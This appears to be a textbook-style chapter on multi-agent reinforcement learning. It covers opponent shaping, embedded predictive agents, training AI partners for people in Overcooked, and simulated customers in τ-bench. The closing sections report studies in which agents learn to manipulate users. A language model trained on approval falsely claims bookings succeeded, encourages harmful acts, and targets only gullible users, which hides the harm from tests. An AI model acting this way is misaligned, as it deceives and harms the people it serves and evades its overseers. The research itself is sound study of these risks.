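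In the example above with p = 0, θ₁ is s and θ₂ is q. The mixed derivative of V₂ is 2, and V₁ rises with q at the rate 2 − s, so the extra term is 2η(2 − s). With s = 0.4, q = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the naive gradient is −0.2 and the extra term is 0.32. Their sum is 0.12, so agent 1 now raises s and reacts more strongly. Once s passes 1/2, agent 2 starts learning to cooperate.

However, LOLA predicts only one learning step ahead. At s = 0.6, the extra term is 0.28, so agent 1 starts to lower s again as soon as q exceeds 0.28. Reacting lowers agent 1's reward more as agent 2 cooperates more, and a single step includes only a small part of the later benefit.

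### When both agents use LOLA

Two LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues call this surprising, because each agent's calculation assumes that the other is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA.

The error can be calculated in matching pennies, where V₁ = 4uv and V₂ = −4uv, and u and v are the players' distances from the equilibrium. Player 1's extra term is −16ηu and player 2's is −16ηv, so each term pulls a player back toward the equilibrium. If both players use the same η for their own steps, the updates are the same as those of the extragradient method, and the players spiral inward instead of outward. But player 1 derived its term by assuming that player 2 would change v by −4ηu, and player 2 actually changes it by −4ηu − 16η²v. With η = 0.25, u = 0.2 and v = 0.1, player 1 expects a change of −0.2, but the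 actual change is −0.3.

If a LOLA agent assumes that its partner also uses LOLA, its own rule becomes more advanced than the one it attributes to its partner, so two such agents are still wrong about each other. In 2022, Willi and colleagues proposed COLA, which instead searches for a pair of update rules, each based on a correct model of the other.

### Learning-aware policy gradients

An agent can avoid assuming a particular learning rule for its partner by playing many games in a row with the same partner and maximizing its total reward over all of them. If the partner's learning rule stays fixed, the partner's changing parameters are a hidden part of the state, and the agent faces a single-agent POMDP. The agent still treats its partner as part of the environment, but only the partner's learning rule has to stay fixed, and its policy can change.

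Meulemans and colleagues derive the policy gradient for this problem. They call their method COALA-PG, for co-agent learning-aware policy gradients. Its main complication is that practical learners update their policies from a batch of B games played in parallel. An action in one game influences the partner's next update, and that update affects all B games that follow. The gradient therefore multiplies ∇ log π for each action by the sum of two terms:

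- 1/B times the remaining reward in the same game
- 1/B times the total reward, across all B parallel runs, in every later game

Suppose B is 100 and cooperating once lowers the agent's reward by 1 now. It also makes the partner slightly more cooperative, which later brings the agent 0.02 more in each of the 100 runs. The two terms are −0.01 and 0.02, so the agent learns to cooperate. If it counted only rewards from the run in which it acted, it would compare a loss of 1 with a gain of 0.02 and learn to defect. Meulemans and colleagues find that M-FOS, an earlier method, also gives the current game too much weight, so it can miss the benefit of shaping its partner.

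COALA-PG then sums these contributions over the batch instead of averaging them, because each action has only about 1/B of the influence on the partner's update, and averaging would shrink that signal further as the batch grew.

COALA-PG requires no second derivatives and no access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. The agent's network receives the history of all the games so far, from which the agent can infer how the partner is changing. Meulemans and colleagues report that the method clearly outperformed earlier methods that also had no model of the partner. It also led to cooperation in a harder test adapted from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments. Cooperating in this test requires a coordinated sequence of actions.

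The derivation still assumes that one agent is learning-aware and the others are naive. If one of them also learns over many games, its learning rule is no longer fixed, and the POMDP changes during training.

### From extortion to cooperation

A learning-aware agent has no reason to be fair to a naive learner. In the example with p = 0, suppose agent 1 sets s to 0.6. Agent 2's average reward is then 0.2q, so it learns to cooperate every time and earns 0.2 per round. Agent 1 earns 1.4, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. Agent 2 can increase its own reward only by increasing agent 1's reward seven times as much. Press and Dyson described such strategies in 2012 and called them extortion. A later section discusses learners that influence people in ways that serve the learner's own objective.

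Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, summarize how extortion can nevertheless end in cooperation. When two extortioners meet, each rewards the other for cooperating more. To see this, let both agents react to each other, with p₁ and s₁ for agent 1 and p₂ and s₂ for agent 2. The fractions of rounds in which they cooperate, x and y, satisfy

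x = p₁ + s₁y

y = p₂ + s₂x

Substituting these into agent 1's reward, 2y − x, gives a gradient for p₁ of

(2s₂ − 1) / (1 − s₁s₂)

The gradient for s₁ has the same sign. So if agent 2's reaction is stronger than 1/2, agent 1 gains by cooperating more, and the same holds with the roles reversed. For example, if both agents have s = 0.6 and p = 0.05, each earns 0.125 per round. If agent 1 raises its p to 0.15, its reward rises to about 0.156 and agent 2's rises to about 0.344. Ordinary gradient learning therefore leads both agents toward cooperation when their reactions are this strong, and toward defection when they are weak.

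Agents must first learn to react that strongly, and they have an incentive to do so against naive learners because they can increase their own reward by extorting them. The explanation therefore requires a mixed population, where agents learn to extort by playing naive learners and start to cooperate when they meet other extortioners.

### Inferring the partner during the game

Earlier methods produced such a mixture by design, with some agents updating often and others learning over longer periods. Weis and colleagues suspected that a varied set of partners would be enough. They trained agents on 100-round games of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used above. Each agent's recurrent network received the full history of the game.

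Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agent received no indication of which kind of partner it had.

They tested advantage actor-critic (A2C), an ordinary learning algorithm that each agent ran independently, and a new one, predictive policy improvement (PPI). A PPI agent trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including its own actions. To choose a move, it simulates 15 rounds ahead with this network and makes the actions with better simulated results more likely.

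Agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with each other, in results averaged over 10 random seeds. In two variants of the experiment, they learned to defect instead:

- The agents knew from the start whether their partner was another learner, and if it was not, they knew its exact strategy.
- The agents trained only with another learning agent and never met the fixed strategies.

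### Why adaptation made the difference

Most of the random strategies do not reward cooperation enough to make it worthwhile. If a strategy reacted only to the agent's last move, with both probabilities drawn at random, s would exceed 1/2 for just one strategy in eight. An agent must therefore work out during the game how its partner reacts, and adjust to it. Weis and colleagues confirmed that a PPI agent trained only with fixed strategies does this within a single game. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the agent's behavior changes with its history while the network's weights stay the same.

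Such an agent can be extorted for the same reason as a naive learner. When Weis and colleagues froze the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to push it into unfair cooperation. The new agent earned about 0.9 per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C. The A2C result is higher than the reward for mutual cooperation, but the irregular course of these games suggests that the agent had found a complicated trick specific to that opponent. When two agents that had learned extortion trained with each other, each made the other more cooperative during a game, and the updates to their weights then reinforced this change.

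All of this happens at once in the main experiment. Partway through training, both kinds of learner started games with other learners by attempting extortion, and cooperation increased as each game went on. They mostly defected when they recognized a fixed strategy that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

The two variants fit this explanation. An agent that knows its partner from the start does not have to adapt to it, so it can defect against every other learner and still respond well to the fixed strategies. An agent that never meets fixed strategies has no incentive to learn to adapt. In either case, other learners can gain nothing by reacting to what the agent does.

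The A2C result matters most for independent learning, because these agents had no model of their partner and no term for its learning. Independent learning alone therefore does not explain why earlier agents defected. The partner adapted within a single game, so the effects of its adaptation appeared in the return that A2C was already maximizing. An adaptive partner with frozen weights is a fixed partner with memory, and an agent that also sees the history can learn how it will respond. A2C still did not account for changes to the partner's weights between games.

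### Limits of the experiment

All of these results come from one game with two players, two actions and small networks. Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach could scale to large language models, which also adapt in context and train on varied data, but the experiment did not include any.

The A2C results also depended on tuning. For each experiment, the researchers searched over several settings and reported the best one. When two A2C extortioners trained with each other, they first moved toward cooperation, but with some of the five seeds they later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Based on the simple model above, another possible cause is that once both agents always cooperate, neither sees a defection, so their rewards no longer favor a strong reaction to one. If the reactions weaken below 1/2, defecting once more brings a higher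 reward.

The game's fixed length is another concern, because agents that know when the game ends should defect in every round if they reason backward from the last one. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a larger network that could count the rounds might learn to defect near the end.

### Agents that predict their own actions

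PPI is a practical approximation of a more general theory, which Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) present in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They start from the regress that LOLA runs into. To predict a partner that is predicting it, an agent also needs a model of itself.

An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about which environment it is in, and it updates them when it observes something. The theory's embedded agents have beliefs about which universe they are in, where a universe specifies the behavior of the agent itself as well as everything around it. An embedded agent therefore also learns from its own actions. After a history h in a repeated game, its prediction of the others' actions a₋ᵢ, given its own action aᵢ, is

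P(a₋ᵢ | h, aᵢ) = Σ w(λ | h, aᵢ) π_λ(a₋ᵢ | h)

The sum runs over universes λ, π_λ gives the others' behavior in that universe, and w is the agent's belief in λ after it counts its own action as evidence. Within each universe, the others choose independently of aᵢ. But different actions make different universes more likely, so the prediction depends on the action the agent is considering. The derivation of the induced MDP assumed no such dependence.

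### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In the theory's main example, an agent plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with conclusive proof that its opponent is an exact copy running the same program. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

An embedded agent reasons that its copy will choose the same action it does. It expects a payoff of 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

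A causal decision theorist objects that the agent's choice has no effect on its copy, and that defecting earns the agent 1 more whether the copy cooperates or defects. On this view, an agent that cooperates confuses evidence about its copy's action with influence over it. Defecting is also optimal in an induced MDP, which holds the copy's behavior fixed.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using the evidential theory. It makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it suits current predictive models, which estimate what tends to accompany an action and do not easily represent the effect of intervening. Neither reason directly answers the causal objection, because the first is about the results of evidential reasoning and the second is about computational convenience.

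This dispute does not arise for programs that read each other's source code, because changing one program does change how the other responds. Lin and colleagues describe FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate because Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, ensures that each can prove the other will cooperate, even though each proof seems to depend on the other. In the twin case, neither agent reads the other's code, and they are linked only by being identical.

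### Agents that are unsure whether they face a copy

An agent will rarely have proof that its partner is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues consider two embedded agents that play repeatedly, care only about the current round and start with the same beliefs. Each assigns probability α to the other being a copy and the remaining probability to the other's policy being an independent random draw. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 1 more than defecting if the partner is a copy and 1 less if it is not, so an agent cooperates once it considers a copy more likely than not.

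Suppose each agent initially assigns probability α = 0.1 to the other being a copy of itself, and both start by defecting. They are in fact identical, so they always make the same move, and each further match makes coincidence less plausible. Suppose also that 5% of random policies always defect against a defector, and that half of the others still defecting stop in each round. After four rounds, a random policy would have defected throughout with probability 0.109. The odds of a copy are then 0.1 to 0.9 × 0.109, slightly better than even, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. With α = 0.04, they would defect forever, because even an endless series of defections could come from one of the 5% of policies that always defect.

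The outcome therefore depends on the agents' initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents, and simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. A causal decision theorist could accept this argument as a reason to expect the other agent to behave similarly and still defect.

Cooperation can also rest on an untested belief. If both agents cooperate because each believes the other would match a defection, neither defects, so neither finds out whether the belief is true. Meulemans and colleagues call such an outcome a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, which correctly predict everything that happens but may be wrong about what would follow an action that no agent takes.

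### The grain of truth

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents approach this kind of equilibrium in repeated games if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth". The condition requires a constant C above 0 such that, for every history h,

ρ(h) ≥ C ν(h)

where ρ(h) is the probability the agent gives to the history and ν(h) is its true probability. The condition holds if the agent gives the true universe some positive weight, however small. Its predictions then converge to the truth, even if the other agents keep learning. The theorem also requires an agent to give every possible history at least some probability, so that it has a prediction for each action it might take.

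The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the true universe contains the agents themselves. Suppose agent 1 considers a set of policies for agent 2 that leaves out agent 2's actual policy. Adding that policy changes agent 1's beliefs and therefore its best response. Agent 1's new policy may now be missing from the set that agent 2 considers, and adding it there can change agent 2's policy again. The set of hypotheses therefore has to contain, from the start, agents that reason with that same set.

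Even very broad sets can fail this requirement. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers roughly every environment that a computer could simulate. But no computer can run AIXI, so its hypotheses exclude any environment that contains a second AIXI, and its predictions about such an environment may never become accurate. Meulemans and colleagues construct a set of universes that meets the requirement, using a predictor that can reason about programs that consult the same predictor. They prove that such a predictor exists, but it is a mathematical ideal, and the guarantee does not extend to trained networks that approximate it.

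## Human partners modeled as part of the environment

The agents in the previous section learned about their partners over many thousands of games. Few people would play that many, so designers who want an agent to work with people usually train or test it with a stand-in, such as a program that imitates human play or a language model that plays a customer. The stand-in follows a fixed policy, so the agent can treat it as part of the environment. The agent's performance with people depends on how closely the stand-in behaves like them.

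### A cloned player in the dynamics

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup served gives both cooks a reward of 20. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

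The researchers first recorded pairs of people playing online. They discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could have earned alone. This left 76 games of about 1,200 steps each, across five kitchen layouts.

| Layout | Main difficulty | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a small space | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Choosing the jobs that suit each cook's side | 17 |
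| Coordination Ring | Getting past each other on a circular route | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Working out a joint plan, since neither cook can serve a dish alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them around it | 15 |

For each layout, they split the games into two sets and used behavior cloning on each set, training a small neural network to predict a player's next action from the current state. One network served as the clone for training, and the other, the proxy human, took the place of a person in tests. Using separate networks meant that an agent could not do well in tests just by exploiting peculiarities of the clone.

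They then put the clone into the environment. At each step, the clone chose the second cook's action, and the simulator computed the next state from both cooks' actions. The learning agent faced an induced MDP, so the researchers could train it with single-agent PPO.

The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other forever, so the researchers made a clone act randomly after three steps in the same position. This rule makes the clone's behavior depend on its recent positions, so the current state alone is no longer strictly enough to predict it. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start also tended to let it do all the work. In every layout except Forced Coordination, the agents therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to playing with the clone.

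### Results with the proxy and with people

Carroll and colleagues compared these agents with two kinds that had never encountered human play. One kind trained by self-play, and the other by population-based training, in which three agents train with one another and mutated copies of the best one replace the worst.

Both kinds scored very well with partners like themselves but much worse with the proxy human, where they struggled to match even a clone playing with the proxy. Agents trained with the clone did better and came closer to a reference agent that had trained with the proxy. The proxy's mistakes cannot explain the whole difference, because the reference agent had the same partner.

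Self-play had made the agents rigid. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited there for soup while their partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they acted as if everyone would go around in one direction, and kept colliding with their human partner until the partner gave way. Agents trained with the clone used both pots and often adapted to their partner's route.

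The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent did better than both alternatives in three layouts and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. Across all five layouts, its advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population-based training).

That analysis left out 41 games, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would react. An agent released to the public would also meet people who do this. When the uncooperative games were included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

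The advantage was also smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people learn during a game. In Cramped Room, self-play agents kept to one path to the serving area even when someone was standing in it. People soon learned to keep out of the way, which the proxy could not do. Such learning mainly helps rigid agents, because people need to adjust less to flexible ones. The clone-trained agent could not learn to use its partner's adaptation, because the clone never adapted during training.

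Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they modeled people as stationary to preserve the Markov property, although real players learn. Their results therefore show that a crude, fixed model of a person can be a better training partner than a copy of the agent, but not that a fixed policy describes people well.

### Why errors about a partner cost more in cooperation

Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go, even though human opponents were also unfamiliar to these agents at first. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why self-play worked in competition. In each tree, the agent picks a branch, and the person then picks one of its two outcomes.

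The first game is zero-sum, so the agent expects the person to pick whatever is worst for the agent. It takes the branch where its worst reward is 3. If the person makes a mistake there, the agent gets 7. In a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can only raise the agent's reward above what it expected.

In the second game, both players receive the same reward. The agent takes the branch that contains an outcome of 8, because it expects the person to choose that outcome. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

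Suppose the agent in the second game could instead take a branch that gives 3 whatever the person does. If the person finds the outcome of 8 with probability q, the risky branch is worth

8q + (1 − q) = 1 + 7q

which exceeds 3 only if q is above 2/7. An agent that assumes a perfect partner sets q to 1 and always takes the risk. With a partner for whom q is 0.1, it averages 1.7.

In the zero-sum game, an agent protects itself by assuming that its opponent will make the move that is worst for it, as minimax-Q does. Littman's ordinary Q-learners did not assume this, so they lacked that protection. Assuming the worst would also be safe in the cooperative game, but the agent would then never try for the payoff of 8, even with a reliable partner. To do well there, it needs a reasonable estimate of q.

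Some methods need such estimates to be fairly accurate. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that searched for good sequences of actions given a model of its partner. It worked well with an exact model of the proxy, but when it used the clone as its model, it got stuck in loops with the proxy and earned little or no reward, partly because the planner and its partner both acted deterministically. Reinforcement learning was less affected by the same kind of error.

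### Varied training partners

A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent sees more situations in training. This variety, rather than the clone's resemblance to people, might explain most of the benefit of training with it. Carroll and colleagues raised this explanation but thought it unlikely, because population-based training should also have provided variety and did not help.

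Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced fictitious co-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained a population of agents by self-play and saved copies of each at several points in training. They then trained a new agent as a best response to the whole collection. Because the early copies are still unskilled, the new agent has to work with partners that differ in ability as well as habits.

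The new agent scored significantly higher with unfamiliar people than agents trained by self-play, with a population, or with a cloned model of a human. People also strongly preferred it as a partner. So training with varied partners can work better than training with a human model, at least one made by simple cloning. The result does not show whether a varied set of accurate human models would work better still.

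An agent trained this way has to infer from its partner's behavior whether the partner is an expert or a beginner.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes agents that train with a range of deliberately imperfect partners. This training also improved coordination with people in a 40-participant test on five Overcooked layouts. But scores were generally lower with people than with other AI agents, which the paper attributes to differences in how well participants knew the game.

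*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) proposes that agents should also influence what their teammates do, and extends the tests to kitchens with three cooks. Its layouts require collaboration, whereas in some other kitchens an agent can score well by following a solo routine.

The kitchen layout can also vary. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each layout, and suggested that training one agent on many layouts might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partner and the kitchen. In its evaluation, 73 people each played one 200-step episode with each of six types of agent, then rated whether the agent had adapted to them, got in their way or frustrated them. Because each person played only one short episode with each agent, the ratings measure first impressions better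 than how a partnership develops.

### Adapting to one person

An agent can also learn about its partner while they play. A common model of human behavior, the Boltzmann model, assumes that people are more likely to choose better actions and that their errors are independent of one another. Real mistakes are more consistent, so someone who takes the long way around the kitchen once will probably do it again.

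*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) assigns probabilities to whole policies and updates them by Bayesian inference during a single episode. For example, suppose half of all partners go clockwise 90% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time. After an agent sees two clockwise trips, the odds are 81 to 1 that its partner is the clockwise type, and the probability of another clockwise trip is 0.89. A model with independent errors would still predict 0.5. In the paper's tests, the method matched imitation-based models at predicting people's behavior and working with them, while using far less data.

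*CooT* (2025) describes another approach, a transformer that adapts to its partner based on their shared history. Its study with 36 people allowed eight episodes with each agent, which gave both sides more time to adjust.

People can also tell the agent what they want, so it doesn't have to infer everything from their moves. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained agents whose behavior a person can set. In the first experiment, they hid the controls to check that the agents were effective compared with ones trained by self-play. In the second, they let people use the controls.

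### People who change

Inferring a partner's policy becomes harder if that policy keeps changing, and scores may not reveal the change. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports two studies of people playing Overcooked. Pairs of people improved over several episodes as they worked out shared strategies. When people were paired with an AI agent, their scores stayed flat, but the division of labor shifted, with people more inclined to deliver dishes than to put onions in the pot.

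In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), Lindner and El-Assady criticize most human models in reinforcement learning for staying the same throughout an interaction, even though users gain knowledge and their energy and motivation vary. They call for models that depend on the person and the context, and that change over time. They also concede that realistic models make learning harder, which is the main reason researchers keep using simple ones.

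Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, built change into the model. They assume that a person follows one strategy z during each interaction and updates it afterwards:

zⁱ⁺¹ = f(zⁱ, τⁱ)

Here i is the interaction number, τⁱ is the robot's experience in interaction i, and f is the person's rule for changing strategy. The rule can differ between people, and one person may switch rules. The robot sees only its own states, actions and rewards, and learns from them to predict the person's next strategy.

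In a test of the RILI method, 22 people played a computer game of tag against a robot. Between rounds, each person chose a hiding place on a circle, and the robot then tried to reach it. Over 15,000 rounds in total, the robot caught people 37% more often with RILI than with LILI, an earlier method that assumes everyone reacts to the robot in the same way.

In a second study, 11 people each chose colored blocks while a robot arm tried to match their choices. The robot had trained with three kinds of simulated people, who copied, avoided or ignored it. It matched real people's choices more often with RILI than with LILI. With LILI, it reached for the middle block 86.7% of the time, although people chose that block in only about a third of rounds. The middle is a safe guess for a robot that cannot predict its partner, because it is never very far from the right block.

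Both studies restricted how people could adapt. In early trials of tag, everyone fled to the point opposite the robot, so the researchers limited each move to a quarter of the circle. In the block task, they asked people to keep to one pattern. The results therefore show that the robot could learn several human rules, but not that it could keep up with people who change their behavior freely.

RILI also changed people's behavior. By the end of the game of tag, they hid more often in the half of the circle nearest the robot's starting point, where it could reach them sooner. The robot had an incentive to cause this because it was maximizing its reward over many rounds.

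### Simulated users of language-model agents

Designers of language-model agents face a similar problem, since testing every version of a customer-service agent with real customers would be slow and expensive. In *τ-bench* (2024), a second language model plays the customer, following a written description of what the customer wants.

The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online store and 50 for an airline, such as returning an order or changing a flight. The agent asks questions, follows company rules and uses software tools to change a database. It succeeds if the database ends in the expected state and the customer has received the necessary information. The simulated customer can answer questions and approve changes but cannot alter the database. The customer's goals are hidden from the agent, and the customer's replies depend on the conversation so far, so the agent faces a POMDP that includes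 the customer.

Real users often have to act as well. Someone whose phone has no connection may need to restart it or turn off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telephone support tasks of this kind. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the simulated user has 30 tools for checking and changing a simulated phone. The agent cannot operate the phone, so it has to explain to the user what to do.

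Barres and colleagues describe this as a decentralized POMDP, a partially observable stochastic game in which all agents share the same reward. But the user is still a fixed language model during testing, so one could treat it as part of the environment's dynamics, as before.

To measure how much shared control lowers the agent's success rate, they ran the same problems without a user, giving the agent a written summary of the fault and direct use of all the tools. When the agent had to work through the user instead, its success rate fell by what appear to be 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. GPT-4.1 solved only 34% of the telephone tasks with a user, compared with 74% of the store tasks and 56% of the airline tasks.

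Poor communication was only one cause of failure. Agents working with a user almost never succeeded on tasks that needed more than seven actions, but agents working alone also struggled with long tasks. In another test, the agent received the full list of correct actions and only had to get the user to carry out their part. The list helped both models, and it helped o4-mini more than GPT-4.1.

Some of the drop may also come from the simulated user. Annotators checked 50 telephone conversations and found user errors in 16% of them, including 6% where the errors made the task impossible. The corresponding rates for the store tasks were 40% and 12%. The simulated user makes fewer mistakes in the telephone tasks because the phone's tools limit what it can do. The agents were models from early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

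### How simulated users differ from people

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers of *τ-bench* with people. In one of them, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

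The simulated customers were easier to serve. They gave more information at once, were more polite and rarely became angry. The table compares one of them, GPT-4o, with the human participants.

| Percentage of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Are polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Switch to a different approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

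Zhou and colleagues combined such comparisons with differences in success rates and in ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Generally more capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

An overall success rate can also hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, selected 18 store tasks in six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated user in five attempts. They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do the same tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. Their measure of error is

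Σ wᵢ | sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated) |

where sᵢ is the success rate at level i and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. By design, the simulated success rates averaged 50% across the levels. The rate with American participants was 45.2%, only about 5 points lower, but the measure of error was 15.1 points.

The agent did better with people than with simulated users on the hardest tasks, and worse on moderately difficult ones. Part of the difference on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time has a 33% chance of five failures in a row, so some of the tasks it failed all five times with a simulated user were still solvable with one. On the tasks it solved 60% of the time with simulated users, the agent succeeded with people only 39% of the time.

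The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The error measure was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

The choice of simulator also affects the agent's measured success rate. On the full set of store tasks, the rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when the only change was replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer. A developer who updated the agent at the same time could easily credit that update for the rise.

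Simulation can also mislead developers about what needs fixing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated users to the agent alone, but only 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the failures with people, the user was the main source, often because they were ambiguous, misunderstood something or only partly followed instructions. An agent that serves people has to cope with such behavior, so a developer who studied only simulated failures would underestimate the problem.

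It is unclear whether better instructions to the simulator would help. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking simulated users to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups they represented worst. When Zhou and colleagues gave one model a description of how human customers behave, its similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, although some of its habits became more human.

Even the human results depend on what counts as success. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people disagreed with the benchmark about 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures, which they considered successful, and 33% of those it scored as successes, which they considered failures or only partly successful. The participants were also playing a role, so they had no real flight or refund to lose through a mistake.

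These errors matter more when the agent trains with a simulated user. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes training in an environment where both the agent and a simulated user can act, as in *τ²-Bench*. A program scores each attempt, and the algorithm updates the agent by comparing groups of attempts. The agent therefore learns to respond well to that simulator, much as the cooks in Overcooked learned to work with the clone. If the simulator always gives its order number without being asked, the agent is unlikely to learn to ask for it.

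Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Developers can then check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

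## Agents whose actions change the people they serve

When reward depends on what users believe or want, an agent can earn reward by changing the users. More realistic simulators would give agents better models of their users, but even an exact model would not remove this problem. Earlier sections described learners that gain by shaping what other artificial learners do, and a system that serves people can have the same incentive.

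### Making a user easier to please

Suppose a user who worries about their diet asks an AI assistant to help them eat better. Each week the assistant either coaches the user or soothes them by saying their diet is fine. It gets a reward of 1 if the user is satisfied that week and 0 otherwise. The user is worried in the first week and in any week right after coaching, and unworried in any week right after soothing. The table shows the probability that the user is satisfied.

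| User's attitude | Assistant coaches | Assistant soothes |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Unworried | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The user's attitude is the state, so the assistant faces an exact MDP with two states. With a discount factor of 0.9, coaching every week is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. Soothing every week earns 0.3 in the first week and 0.9 in each later one, which is worth

0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.4

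The optimal policy is therefore to soothe. The user ends up satisfied in 90% of weeks but never gets the help they asked for.

A less accurate model would have led to better help. If the assistant wrongly assumed the user would always stay worried, it would expect 6 from coaching and 3 from soothing, so it would coach.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a similar assistant that learns to calm its user's health concerns instead of encouraging better habits. They point out that a system can learn this without an explicit model of the user. Users' changing preferences are part of the environment's dynamics, and a learner that maximizes total reward must learn those dynamics at least implicitly.

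### Language models trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what language models learn when user approval is their reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The experiments used about 128,000 starting situations in four settings.

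| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drug use or theft | To encourage users who approve of encouragement |
| Booking assistance | A booking fails, and the user cannot see the error | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks and nudge the user toward trying it |
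| Political questions | A question reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also increased in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

The settings differ in how much the model changes the user. In therapy talk and political questions, the model mostly learned to say what users already wanted to hear. In booking assistance, it won approval by making users believe something false. Action advice is closest to the diet example, because the model's advice affected what users did, and what they did affected their later ratings. But Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, because the simulated users had a good experience after taking the harmful action.

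Not every user would realistically reward bad advice, so for therapy talk the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. The simulated histories of gameable users included hints that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, but the result did not depend on these particular hints.

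Targeting gameable users increases the model's reward because they reward different answers than other users do. An agent that infers whether its partner in Overcooked is a beginner or an expert uses the same kind of evidence to be more helpful. Targeting also makes the harm difficult to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

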